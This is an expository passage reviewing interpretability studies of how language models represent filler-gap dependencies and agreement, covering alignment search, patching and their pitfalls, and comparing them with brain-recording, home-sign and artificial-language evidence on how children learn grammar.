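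Patching replaces everything a component produces, although one component may carry several kinds of information at once. Distributed alignment search tries to swap only one of them. It treats the activations at one layer and one word as a point in a space with a dimension for every unit, and looks for a single direction in that space that controls the prediction. The intervention is

h̃ = h_base + aaᵀ(h_source − h_base)

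Here h_base is the list of activations for the "that" sentence, h_source is the list for the "who" sentence, and a is the direction, a list of numbers whose squares add up to one. Multiplying the difference between the two lists of activations by aᵀ gives how far apart they are along that direction. Multiplying the result by a gives the change to h_base, which moves it by the same distance along a and leaves everything at right angles to a unchanged.

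Suppose there are only two units, and h_base is (1, 4), h_source is (5, 2) and a is (1, 0). The result is (5, 4), so the first unit takes its value from the "who" sentence and the second keeps its value from the "that" sentence. In practice, the direction a usually combines many units. A training procedure finds it by adjusting a, but not the model, until the model predicts a full stop when its unit values for the "that" sentence are altered in this way. The researcher then tries the same direction on new sentences.

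The usual score for these interventions adds two logarithms:

effect = log[P(him) / P(full stop)] before + log[P(full stop) / P(him)] after

Suppose the model gives "him" a probability of 20% and the full stop 1%, and the intervention swaps these probabilities. Each ratio is 20, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the effect is about 6. An intervention that changes nothing has an effect of zero.

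A probe does not change the model's computation, so it can show only that information is present. Patching and alignment search are causal interventions, in which researchers change an internal state and observe the output to test whether the rest of the network responds to the information.

### One link or seven?

Behavioural experiments had not settled whether models share a mechanism across filler-gap constructions. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) describes a study by Howitt and colleagues in which adding examples of one construction to a network's training text did not help the network with other constructions. Other researchers had found some evidence of sharing by testing whether exposure to one kind of sentence changed a model's expectations about another.

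In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) applied alignment search to seven constructions in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him. |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him. |
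| Direct question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him? |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was… | The boy and the man liked him. |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy. |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was… | That the man liked it… |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy. |

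The researchers trained a direction on six of the seven constructions and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each construction. They also tested the directions on two kinds of sentence without fillers. One kind tested whether a verb agrees with its subject. The other contrasted verbs that need an object, such as "liked", with verbs that don't, such as "ran". This contrast also changes the probabilities of "him" and the full stop, so the directions should have worked there too if the search had merely found a way to make full stops more likely.

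In the one-clause sentences, the directions worked significantly better on filler-gap constructions than on either control, at every word position from the filler onwards. This held even for constructions left out of the training. The models therefore appear to represent a filler that has not yet been matched to its gap in a similar way across sentences that look different.

The sharing was incomplete. A direction trained on sentences with "who" worked less well on sentences with "what", even within the same construction, although standard accounts of English grammar treat the two alike. Directions trained on one-clause sentences also transferred poorly to longer ones, such as "I know who the woman said that the man liked". They worked up to the first verb after "who" ("said"), failed there, and gradually recovered towards the second ("liked"). A model that processes words from left to right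 has no evidence that another clause is coming until it reaches "said".

Boguraev and colleagues also measured how well each construction's direction worked on the others. They proposed that models develop robust mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for rare ones. Pseudo-clefts, which are rare, benefited greatly from other constructions' directions. But relative clauses, the most common construction, helped the others little, and topicalisation, which is rare, benefited little. The researchers suggest that both are exceptions because they differ so much from the other constructions. This explanation is weak evidence because they devised it after seeing the results, and they tested only seven constructions.

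Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, patched each attention head in Pythia 1B separately to find the components involved in the same seven constructions, using a wider vocabulary. Three of the model's 128 heads, all in its middle layers, stood out in every construction. Early layers process the filler, these heads bring the information to the verb, and later layers turn it into a prediction. The pattern was different when the model had to name the country of a given capital city, with the two words a similar distance apart. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma models also used a small number of heads for all seven constructions.

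The two studies support different claims about what constructions share. Kumon and Yanaka patched each construction with activations from the same construction. Their results show that information about the filler passes through the same heads across constructions, but it might take a different form in clefts than in questions. Alignment search tests whether the form is the same, because a direction found in questions has to work unchanged in clefts. But it examines the combined activations at each layer, which could be similar even if different heads produced them.

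Kumon and Yanaka also studied "any" and "ever", which English allows only in certain contexts, such as after "no", in questions, in conditionals with "if" and with superlatives. For example, "No student liked any of them" is grammatical, but "The student liked any of them" is not. They patched eight such contexts and found no common mechanism. After "no", for instance, the information reached the end of the sentence in earlier layers than in most other contexts, and conditionals and superlatives relied on different heads.

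According to Kumon and Yanaka, an earlier study by Jumelet and colleagues, from 2021, used probes and concluded that a small network relied on a single general property of these contexts. In such contexts, a statement about a group implies the same statement about any smaller part of it. For example, "No student left" implies "No tall student left", whereas "Some student left" does not imply "Some tall student left". The two studies used different kinds of network, so they may both be right. But a probe could also find this property in a network that never uses it to predict "any".

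Scores on minimal pairs would not have revealed this difference between filler-gap sentences and those with "any".

### A model with a child's supply of words

Pythia models train on far more text than a child hears, so Desai and Nair repeated the alignment search on a small GPT-2-style model from the BabyLM challenge. They examined it at 19 points during training, from one million to 100 million tokens (words or word pieces). They compared direct questions, which children hear very often, with topicalisation, which is almost absent from speech to children.

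When the researchers trained and tested a direction on questions, its effect was about 0.8 at one million tokens, 3 at 10 million and 10.6 at 100 million. This means the intervention multiplied the odds of the expected continuation by about 2, 20 and 40,000 respectively. Effects were smaller when the researchers trained the direction on one construction and tested it on the other.

| Direction trained on | Tested on | Effect at 100 million tokens |
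|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.6 |
| Topicalisation | Topicalisation | 9.8 |
| Topicalisation | Questions | 7.8 |
| Questions | Topicalisation | 6.2 |

So even a model trained on limited text comes to represent fillers in partly the same way in a frequent construction and a rare one. Desai and Nair emphasise how late this happens. The model's effects exceeded 8, which they count as strong, only after about 50 million tokens. The BabyLM organisers equate 10 million words with the experience of a child between two and five, and 100 million with that of a child of about 12. Yet experiments by Perkins and Lidz suggest that children are sensitive to filler-gap dependencies at about 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that human learners need biases specific to language.

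The delay is less certain than these figures imply. By the estimate Yedetore and colleagues used, a child who hears speech at a steady rate would have heard 5 to 16 million words by 18 months. That may be enough to reach the stage of training where the model's effect was about 3. Nobody knows whether an effect of 3 represents more or less sensitivity than an 18-month-old has, because researchers infer the child's sensitivity from looking or listening and the model's from an intervention. The threshold of 8 is based on results from other language models, not on children.

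The small effect at one million tokens may also reflect the model's behaviour. If a researcher replaced the model's entire internal state after "Did the teacher like" with its state after "Who did the teacher like", the model would behave as it does after the "who" sentence. The effect would equal the difference between its ordinary predictions for the two sentences. For example, if a model early in training gave "him" twice the probability of a question mark after one sentence and the same probability after the other, a complete swap would have an effect of the logarithm of 2, about 0.7. Alignment search could produce a somewhat larger or smaller effect than a complete swap, but part of the rise from 0.8 to 10.6 probably shows only that the model was learning to give different predictions for the two sentences. It would be more informative to compare the internal effect with the model's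 ordinary predictions at each checkpoint, and to see whether transfer between constructions lags behind.

Even if the delay is real, a better general learner might need less text, as Lan and colleagues accepted for parasitic gaps.

### Agreement and other languages

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, on all 67 sets of minimal pairs in BLiMP. For each set, they selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When they split a set in half and repeated the search on each half, between 63% and 95% of the selected units were the same, compared with about 1% by chance.

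The units selected for subject-verb agreement ("the dogs bark"), determiner-noun agreement ("these dogs") and pronoun-antecedent agreement ("Katherine… herself") overlapped with one another by 15% to 23%, but with the units for other areas of grammar by only 6% to 8%. No unit appeared in all 67 selections, which counts against the idea that these models have general-purpose units for syntax.

It is less clear whether the shared units are specific to grammar. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs to change the meaning of sentences while keeping them grammatical, the selected units still overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. They also recorded activity at the end of each sentence, so some units may respond to an error after other units have detected it. They describe their analyses as primarily correlational.

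Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested whether mechanisms carry over between languages. Using four models and 15 languages, they trained a direction on sentences in one language, such as Italian, and tested it on sentences in another, such as Bulgarian. Directions for number agreement, pronoun gender and filler-gap questions all transferred better than the main controls, and transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared 57 languages and also found that similar languages shared more agreement units. Because the two teams used different methods, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. However, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues tested filler-gap questions in only seven languages, all European.

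### Predicting what a model will do next

If researchers have found how a model works, they should be able to predict its behaviour in cases they have not examined. Kumon and Yanaka tested their three heads this way. They had identified the heads using sentences with a missing object. They then multiplied the heads' output by a factor between 0.8 and 1.5 and ran the model on BLiMP. Strengthening the heads improved scores on most of the filler-gap sets and left the rest unchanged, usually because those scores were already close to the maximum. Scores also improved on sentences with a missing subject or a missing object of a preposition, which had not been used to find the heads.

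The improvement also extended to some sentences without fillers. Subject-verb agreement improved, but only where other words separated the subject from the verb. Performance did not noticeably improve with "any", with pronouns or with the restrictions on where gaps can occur. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may help connect distant words more generally. The results on the new sentences thus confirmed that the heads matter, but cast doubt on the label "filler-gap mechanism".

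Kryvosheieva and colleagues used half of each BLiMP set to find units, switched those units off and tested each model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 when they switched off the same number of random units. But the drop was 21 points in one model and less than one point in another. The models used the same units much more consistently for some areas of grammar than for others, and this consistency did not predict how much accuracy fell.

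The proposal that rare constructions borrow from common ones has done worse in tests. Desai and Nair used it to predict that directions trained on questions would work better on topicalisation than the reverse, but they found the opposite. With more training, the difference disappeared. In the multilingual study, Boguraev and colleagues expected languages with more training text to be the main sources of transfer, but found little evidence for this. The languages that were the largest sources of transfer also tended to receive the most, and their grammar usually resembled that of many others in the study. Transfer between languages may work differently from transfer between constructions, but so far the proposal's predictions have failed outside the study that produced it.

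None of these experiments shows that internal evidence predicts a model's behaviour better than its past behaviour does. They mostly test predictions about what a model will do after someone has altered it, and past behaviour is no guide to that. To compare the two kinds of evidence fairly on an unaltered model, researchers could predict which of a thousand new sentences it will get wrong, once from its results on similar sentences and once from the activity of the three heads. If the heads gave better predictions, especially for unfamiliar kinds of sentence, researchers who only want to forecast behaviour would also have a reason to look inside the model.

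### Searches that find too much

Alignment search learns its direction from examples, so the direction may depend on features peculiar to them. Kumon and Yanaka trained directions on sentences built from one set of words and templates. The directions worked on new sentences built from the same set, but not on sentences with an entirely different vocabulary and new templates. Activation patching gave consistent results on both kinds of sentence.

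This is a problem for the English filler-gap study and for Desai and Nair, since both rely on alignment search with a limited range of templates. Alignment search and patching are not quite comparable, though, because patching involves no learning. The researcher copies whatever a head produces for each new pair of sentences, so patching tests whether the information stays in the same location, while alignment search also requires it to take the same form. A direction may fail on new vocabulary because the search overfitted, or because the model represents fillers differently when the words change. Either explanation would weaken the claim that the model uses one abstract representation for all filler-gap sentences.

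In a related check inspired by Kumon and Yanaka, the researchers in the multilingual study trained a direction using one pair of next words, such as "is" and "are", and tested it with another, such as "has" and "have". The agreement directions clearly worked with the new words. The filler-gap directions worked better than directions for other areas of grammar, but their effect on suitable new words was mostly not significantly larger than their effect on arbitrary ones such as "dog" and "give". The researchers attribute this partly to having fewer languages for filler-gap sentences. The evidence that directions are abstract is therefore stronger for agreement than for filler-gap sentences.

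A stricter test would involve no training. A researcher could save the output of the three heads as the model processes a question and insert it directly as the model processes a cleft. If the model then predicted a gap, the result could not be attributed to a search procedure.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raised a more general objection. Alignment search can look only for directions in a network's activations, but the network might store information in a more complicated form. Researchers could allow for this by passing the activations through a flexible function, swapping part of the result and converting it back. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the function can be as complicated as we like, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task can be matched with any algorithm for that task.

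This is possible because a network's activations usually still contain enough information to identify the input. A flexible enough function can identify the input, compute the answer the algorithm would give, and produce activations that lead to that answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the function performed.

The experiments confirmed this. Sutter and colleagues used the task in which a model has to work out that John gave the drink to Mary. With flexible functions, they matched an algorithm for the task with 100% accuracy to untrained Pythia models, whose connections were still random. With straight directions, they came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training. Limiting the search to straight directions therefore avoids the worst problem, but it misses anything that a network stores in another form. Researchers had a similar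 dispute about probes, since a powerful probe may learn to solve the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Researchers can check both methods by repeating the search on an untrained network, where any success must come from the search.

Even straight directions can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to find a rule that no competent model should follow: men take singular verbs and women take plural ones. They imagine a model with a spare unit that records the subject's gender but has no connections to later parts of the network. In the invented figures below, the model outputs "is" when its value for grammatical number is negative and "are" when it is positive.

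| | Gender (unused) | Number (used) |
|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −2 | −1 |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 2 | −1 |
| The "man" sentence after the intervention | 0 | 1 |

The model correctly predicts "is" after both sentences. If we choose a direction a halfway between the two columns, about (0.71, 0.71), the formula turns the difference of (4, 0) between the sentences into a shift of (2, 2). The number value rises from −1 to 1, and the model predicts "are". This seems to show that gender controls the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it. The result arises because the tilted direction turns a difference in gender into a change in number.

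The researchers found such directions in an ordinary model, Pythia 1B, without adding any units. A search slightly more flexible than the standard one produced strong effects. The standard search also produced some effect, though less consistently. Boguraev and Mahowald, who worked on the English filler-gap study, were among those who raised this objection.

The objection does not overturn the filler-gap results. A direction found in questions works on clefts only if it can also distinguish clefts from similar sentences without a gap, so the successful transfers show the constructions share something inside the model. But the model might not normally use what they share to predict the gap. Patching a whole head is less open to this objection, because it inserts an output the head produced rather than combining unrelated properties along a new direction.

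One of two checks that Sutter and colleagues propose for such spurious connections is to map how the model's output changes as its activations move around the space near a direction. For the real rule, number agreement, singular and plural sentences lie in the regions where the model produces singular and plural verbs respectively. For the false gender rule, all the sentences lie in the singular region, and they differ by gender along a direction at right angles to the change that produces a plural verb.

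The other check is to remove the supposed mechanism and see whether the model can still do the task. The researchers had found directions in a Llama model that appeared to control whether it carried a one when adding two-digit numbers. When they removed those directions, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model did not need them, but not proof, because other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

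A genuine mechanism may still have more than one description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to report whether exactly one of two inputs was on. A machine could do this by checking that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. It could also check for either "first on, second off" or "second on, first off". The network was small enough that the researchers could test every candidate explanation of certain kinds. They found that several parts of the network could each do the whole task, and that each part had several possible interpretations. More than one algorithm passed the intervention tests perfectly, and the same algorithm could pass when matched to different parts of the network.

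These explanations conflict over which units do what. The problem may be less severe for grammar, because a theory of filler-gap sentences has to work for thousands of sentences, while an explanation of a task with only four possible inputs has to work for just those four. But for a large model, researchers usually test one or two explanations they already have in mind, so they may not notice another that works equally well. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept any explanation that predicts a network's behaviour or lets them control it. Researchers who want a single explanation would have to set stricter criteria or require it to pass several kinds of test.

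### What an intervention can establish

These studies test behaviour both before and after intervening inside the model. Boguraev and colleagues first checked that their models' probabilities were sensible in all 15 languages, and found accuracy of at least 90% in 115 of 128 combinations of model and sentence template. There would have been little point in looking for a grammatical mechanism in a model that got the grammar wrong. After intervening, they judged the result by the probability of the next word.

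An intervention therefore tests behaviour under conditions that no sentence could create, like adding buttons to one of Moore's machines. It can reveal differences between systems that respond alike to every sentence. Recording alone could distinguish He and colleagues' two networks, but only because the researchers already knew how both worked.

The choice of sentences also limits what a researcher can conclude about the meaning of an internal state. A direction that distinguishes "I know who the man liked" from "I know that the man liked" might mean that a filler has not yet been matched to its gap, or that the next verb needs no object after it. Under both interpretations, the model should expect a full stop after "liked" in the first sentence. A researcher could test between them with "I know who liked", where "who" is already the subject and the verb still needs an object. If adding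 the direction at "liked" made the model expect a full stop there too, the direction would probably mean that no object is needed.

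## What can be learned about children beyond what they say and do

Researchers can't run experiments like these on children, because no ethics committee would let them operate on a healthy brain to see how it works, or deliberately keep a child from hearing part of her language. But they can record brain activity through the scalp or in a scanner, and sometimes from electrodes that doctors have implanted to treat an illness. They can study children whose circumstances have cut them off from language. They can also teach infants part of an unfamiliar language in a few minutes, so that they know everything the infants have heard of it.

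### Electrical responses to grammatical errors

Electrodes on the scalp record the combined activity of large numbers of brain cells. They track this activity to the millisecond but show only roughly where it comes from. When adults hear an ungrammatical sentence, the voltage towards the back of the head typically becomes more positive about 600 milliseconds after the error. Researchers call this response the P600, and many think it reflects revising the sentence or fitting it together. Toddlers only have to listen, so the method avoids many of the task demands that can hide what children know.

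Oberecker and colleagues found a similar response in German two-year-olds who heard "Der Löwe im brüllt" ("The lion in-the roars"). But the toddlers had probably never heard "im" directly before "brüllt", so they may have reacted to an unfamiliar pair of words rather than a broken rule. Bernal, Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues (2010) designed French sentences to rule out this explanation, as did Brusini, Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues (2016) in *ERP evidence for on-line syntactic computations in 2-year-olds*.

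| Study | Ungrammatical words | What a toddler without a rule might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Oberecker and colleagues | "im brüllt" ("in-the roars") | A new pair of words |
| Bernal and colleagues | "je la poire" ("I pear it") | A new group of three words, though each pair is familiar |
| Brusini and colleagues | "elle le touse" ("she touses it", where "touse" is a noun) | Nothing obvious, because the correct sentences are just as unfamiliar |

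Brusini and colleagues taught 24-month-olds two invented nouns and two invented verbs, such as "touse" for a toy triceratops and "pouner" for saddling a horse. The French word "le" means "the" before a noun and "it" before a verb. While learning the new words, the toddlers never heard them preceded by "le". In the test, they heard correct sentences such as "L'indien pousse le touse" ("The Indian pushes the touse") and incorrect ones such as "Alors, elle le touse de joie" ("Then, she touses it happily"). The incorrect sentences produced a negative brain response 100 to 400 milliseconds after the new word began and a positive one at 700 to 900 milliseconds.

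The toddlers must have worked out that "touse" was a noun and expected a verb after "elle le". This is good evidence that they had general categories of words, but weaker evidence that they understood the structure of the whole sentence. In the researchers' examples, the word before "le" is enough to show what should come after it. If that word is a verb like "pousse", a noun should follow "le", and if it is "elle" or a name, a verb should follow.

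Brusini and colleagues also conclude that toddlers and adults "perform similar syntactic computations", because their late responses looked alike. However, different computations can produce similar voltages. *Processing canonical and non-canonical word orders in Turkish* summarises evidence that the responses come later in two-year-olds than in adults, and still tend to be later and weaker in six-year-olds.

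Most of what this experiment shows about rules comes from the choice of sentences. Researchers could have ruled out memorised strings just as well by playing the same sentences and measuring where toddlers looked. The electrodes add timing by showing that toddlers detect the error within a second.

### Scans and implanted electrodes

Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. It locates the activity to within a few millimetres but blurs its timing over several seconds. The person has to lie still in a loud machine, which few two-year-olds will do. In *The emergence of the language system in the toddler brain*, Olson, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to scan 89 toddlers and got usable data from 29, aged 19 to 36 months.

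The toddlers watched clips from *Sesame Street* in which puppets talked, sometimes with the speech played backwards. Regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes that process language in adults responded more to normal speech than to reversed speech. The response was weaker than in adults, and the matching regions on the right showed no significant difference between the two kinds of speech. *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization* reports reliable responses in the same two lobes in children aged four to six.

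These scans show where the brain responds to speech the child can understand, but not which rules it uses. A toddler who recognised a few words and knew no grammar would probably also respond more to normal speech. The scans also don't show that a child needs these regions. Olson and colleagues cite evidence that a child whose left hemisphere is injured very early may still develop normal or nearly normal language skills, while similar damage in adults typically causes serious language problems. A scan, like a probe in a language model, can detect activity that the system doesn't need.

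Doctors sometimes place thin electrodes inside the brains of people with severe epilepsy for several days as part of their treatment. *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain* (Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 46 such patients in Paris, aged 2 to 46, while they listened to an audiobook of *Le Petit Prince*. The patients had more than 7,400 electrodes in total and heard about 40 minutes of the story on average. Guardians gave consent for the children, and the patients knew that taking part would not affect their treatment.

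The researchers labelled each speech sound with features such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, and each word with its frequency and its class, such as noun or verb. They then tried to predict the signal at each electrode from these labels and tested the predictions on recordings they had set aside. To isolate the contribution of words, they calculated

ΔR = R(sounds and words) − R(sounds only)

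where R is the correlation between the predicted and the recorded signal. In the superior temporal gyrus, a region that processes speech, R for sounds and words together was 0.053 in children aged two to five and 0.129 in those aged six to eleven. Squaring these figures shows that the labels accounted for about 0.3% and 1.7% of the variation in the signal. Most of the rest would be noise and activity unrelated to the labels.

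Evanson and colleagues also used brain activity to identify features of the speech. Their success with sounds did not differ significantly between age groups. They had less success with words in the youngest children than in older patients, and in the youngest group they could not detect word features in several frontal, parietal and temporal regions. They conclude that the brain represents speech sounds early and that its representation of words spreads to more regions as children grow.

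The recordings are evidence about where, when and at what age the brain responds to features of speech. The youngest children may have known fewer of the words in the story or paid less attention to it. Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that epilepsy may have affected the results and that they could not use the story to isolate rare structures such as long-distance dependencies. The recordings therefore can't show how a child connects "who" to a gap. The method also misses the period when children start to learn language, because doctors rarely implant such electrodes before the age of two, as the skull is not rigid enough.

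Evanson and colleagues then replaced their labels with activations from two networks: wav2vec 2.0, trained on recorded speech, and Llama 3.1, trained on text. Even before training, both networks' activations predicted brain responses, and training improved the predictions. For Llama, training improved them more in the two older groups than in the youngest. The researchers suggest that a model's training partly resembles the development of a child's brain.

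This comparison uses only the beginning and end of training, which for Llama covered 15.6 trillion word pieces. A better test would include versions of the model from partway through. If training resembles development, early versions should best match younger children, and later versions older ones.

### Why a brain and a model might match

Evanson and colleagues could detect information about a word in the recordings up to a second before the word began. The patients' brains may have been predicting the word, but the words in a story also help to predict one another. A noun often follows "le", so a program could use the brain's response to "le" to predict a noun, even if the brain had predicted nothing.

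Matches between brains and language models raise the same problem. An untrained network has learned no language, so if its activations predict brain responses, the match must come from something simpler, such as when each word begins. *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (2023) reports that simple features of the stimulus fully explain why speech models match the brain's later language regions, but explain little of the match for text models. In *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022), a text model still matched language regions strongly after researchers disrupted its next-word prediction and its information about combinations of words. Text models therefore seem to share more with the brain than the timing and sound of speech, but what they share need not be grammar.

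In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) applied stricter controls to three main collections of brain recordings. One control shifts a model's activations in time so that they no longer line up with the words the person heard. If the shifted activations predict the brain's responses just as well, the match cannot depend on how the model processed those words. Other controls replace the activations with random numbers that share some of their statistical properties. The model did better than a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but in none of those 196 did it also beat the best of these controls.

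Jia concludes that prediction scores are not enough to show that models and brains process language alike, but the results do not show that every reported match is spurious. Only 35 of the 414 raw scores were above zero. Because the models mostly failed to predict these recordings, the study is a limited test of why predictions succeed. In one collection, recordings from different people failed to match each other on one of Jia's other criteria, so a model's failure on that criterion would mean little there.

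Even a match that survived every control would need to be interpreted using what people say and do. Researchers associate the P600 with grammar because it follows sentences that speakers reject. They know that a region processes language because it responds to speech that people understand. Brain recordings can reveal sensitivity in a child who is too young to answer questions, but researchers need behavioural evidence to work out what the child is sensitive to.

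### A child with no language to copy

Researchers are not allowed to deprive a child of language, but some deaf children grow up without one they can use, because they cannot hear enough speech to learn from it and their hearing parents do not use a sign language with them. Many of these children invent their own gestures, known as home sign. In *Statistical evidence that a child can create a combinatorial linguistic system*, Goldin-Meadow and Yang (2017) analysed the gestures of one such child, David, from 11 home recordings made when he was between two years ten months and five years two months old.

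David could refer to a bird by pointing at it or by flapping his hands at his shoulders. He also combined gestures, for example by pointing at a jar and then miming opening it. Goldin-Meadow and Yang applied the test that Yang had developed for "the" and "a". For each pair of alternatives, they counted how many of the things David referred to appeared with both, and compared that number with the number expected if he combined gestures freely. The table shows four of their 12 comparisons.

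| Alternatives | Things referred to | Total uses | Average preference (b) | Expected with both | Observed with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing at a thing or using a noun gesture | 392 | 2,297 | 0.924 | 19% | 22% |
| Describing an action or a state | 313 | 2,199 | 0.780 | 42% | 39% |
| Action with or without an object, as in "I open the jar" and "I dance" | 238 | 1,300 | 0.878 | 26% | 25% |
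| Saying where a thing belongs or whose it is | 83 | 153 | 0.895 | 11% | 13% |

The expected and observed values agreed closely across all 12 comparisons, with a score of 0.975 out of 1. Goldin-Meadow and Yang conclude that David combined his gestures productively. They add that he could not have memorised the combinations from other people, because nobody around him used such a system. His parents gestured while they talked, but earlier research had found that their gestures were not a model for his.

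The agreement is less impressive than the figure makes it look, because the comparisons overlap. For example, the 1,300 uses in the third row also appear in several other comparisons, sorted in different ways. A child with fixed habits might also pass the test, and this is harder to rule out than in English because there is no usual value of b for a system that only one child uses. David did refer to 88 things with both a pointing gesture and a noun gesture, so he was not simply repeating one fixed gesture for each of them.

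David is also only one child, and researchers had to decide what each of his gestures meant. *Emergent Morphology in Child Homesign* reports on four other deaf children, whose average age was about eight. Their homesign systems differed, but all four used handshapes and movements productively to express number.

Home sign is strong evidence that a child can start combining symbols without copying combinations from anyone. It doesn't show whether this ability is specific to language. A child might combine gestures for a jar and for opening just because they can think about both. Home sign also gives little support to linguists' claim that restrictions on gaps are inborn, because combining gestures is much simpler than following those restrictions.

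Unlike David, a network that has never been trained on language produces random words. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language input, because David could also see, act and try to get things from other people, which a text model can't do.

### Languages taught in minutes

In some artificial-language experiments, infants hear strings of invented syllables with the pattern A X B, where the first syllable determines the last and the middle one varies. In a made-up example, strings that start with "pel" always end with "rud", and strings that start with "vot" always end with "jic". The researcher then plays strings that keep or break the pattern and measures whether the infants respond differently to them.

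*Precursors to Natural Grammar Learning* (Friederici, Mueller and Oberecker, 2011) reviews studies in which infants heard, for about three minutes, strings whose first and last syllables went together. When the middle syllable varied a great deal, 17-month-olds learned the pattern, but 12- and 15-month-olds did not. The measure is behavioural, but because the researchers control the input, they can learn something about the mechanism. If infants stored whole strings, more variety in the middle should make learning harder. If they track which syllables reliably go together, variety should help, because it makes the connection between the first and last syllables stand out.

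Friederici and colleagues combined this approach with electrical recordings of younger infants. They played Italian sentences to four-month-old German infants. In Italian, "sta" goes with a verb ending in "-ando", as in "sta cantando" ("is singing"), and "può" goes with one ending in "-are", as in "può cantare" ("can sing"). The infants heard 256 correct sentences with 32 different verbs, for about 13 minutes in total. After each quarter of these sentences, they heard a test set that mixed correct sentences with ones that had the wrong verb ending.

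The researchers tested 74 infants and could use the data from 34. Across the four tests, wrong endings produced a more positive response, mainly between 640 and 1,040 milliseconds after the ending began. The response was absent in the first test and significant in the last, which suggests that the infants learned during the session. But the difference between the first and last tests was only marginally significant (p = 0.06), and each infant supplied only about five usable trials of each kind per test.

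Friederici and colleagues think the four-month-olds probably learned which sounds go together, perhaps only the vowels, so the result does not mean that they know Italian grammar. Weyers, Männel and Mueller (2022), in *Constraints on infants' ability to extract non-adjacent dependencies from vowels and consonants*, note that earlier research linked such learning to how mature an infant's processing of pitch is, which also suggests that it depends on hearing rather than grammar. The infants in the Italian study were much younger than those who learned the A X B pattern, but they also had over four times as long to learn, so the electrodes may not be the only reason they succeeded at a younger age.

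It is uncertain how much a few minutes of learning can reveal about learning that takes years. *Syntactic learning by mere exposure*, a study of adults, notes that hearing many similar sentences in a short time might teach people particular items rather than general rules, but that the opposite is also possible. Artificial languages can show what an infant can learn from a certain kind of input, but she may learn her own language differently.

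### Unequal access

| | Child | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the input | Minutes of an unfamiliar language, or circumstances such as deafness | Any text, for the whole of training |
| Repeating the learning from the same starting point | Impossible | As often as the budget allows |
| Recording internal activity | Blurred signals from outside, or electrodes in a few patients | Every activation |
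| Changing internal activity | Only through illness or medical treatment | Any activation |

Vázquez Martínez and Yang are right that researchers do not fully understand either kind of learner, but the obstacles are different. Anyone with a copy of a model can test a proposed mechanism by changing the model, so relying on behaviour alone is a choice. Outsiders usually cannot do this with commercial models, but only because the companies withhold access. Researchers have no comparable way to test which rule a child's brain uses. Their best evidence on that question is still mostly behaviour, or brain responses to sentences that they chose using behavioural evidence.

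This difference also limits comparisons between models and children. Kumon and Yanaka identified three attention heads that matter in filler-gap sentences, but no recording from a child is detailed enough to show whether her brain has anything similar. Until such recordings exist, a mechanism found in a model is at most a hypothesis about children. The lack of a matching discovery is not evidence that children work differently, because nobody has been able to look for a similar mechanism in children.

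A fairer comparison would give infants and a network the same short experiment. Researchers could train the network on recordings of German speech, then on the 256 Italian sentences, and test whether it predicts the right endings. If it did, they could look inside it to see whether it relied on the vowels, the consonants or the whole syllables. They could then play infants new sentences in which these cues conflict. If the infants responded to a different cue from the network, the two would have learned the same pattern in different ways.
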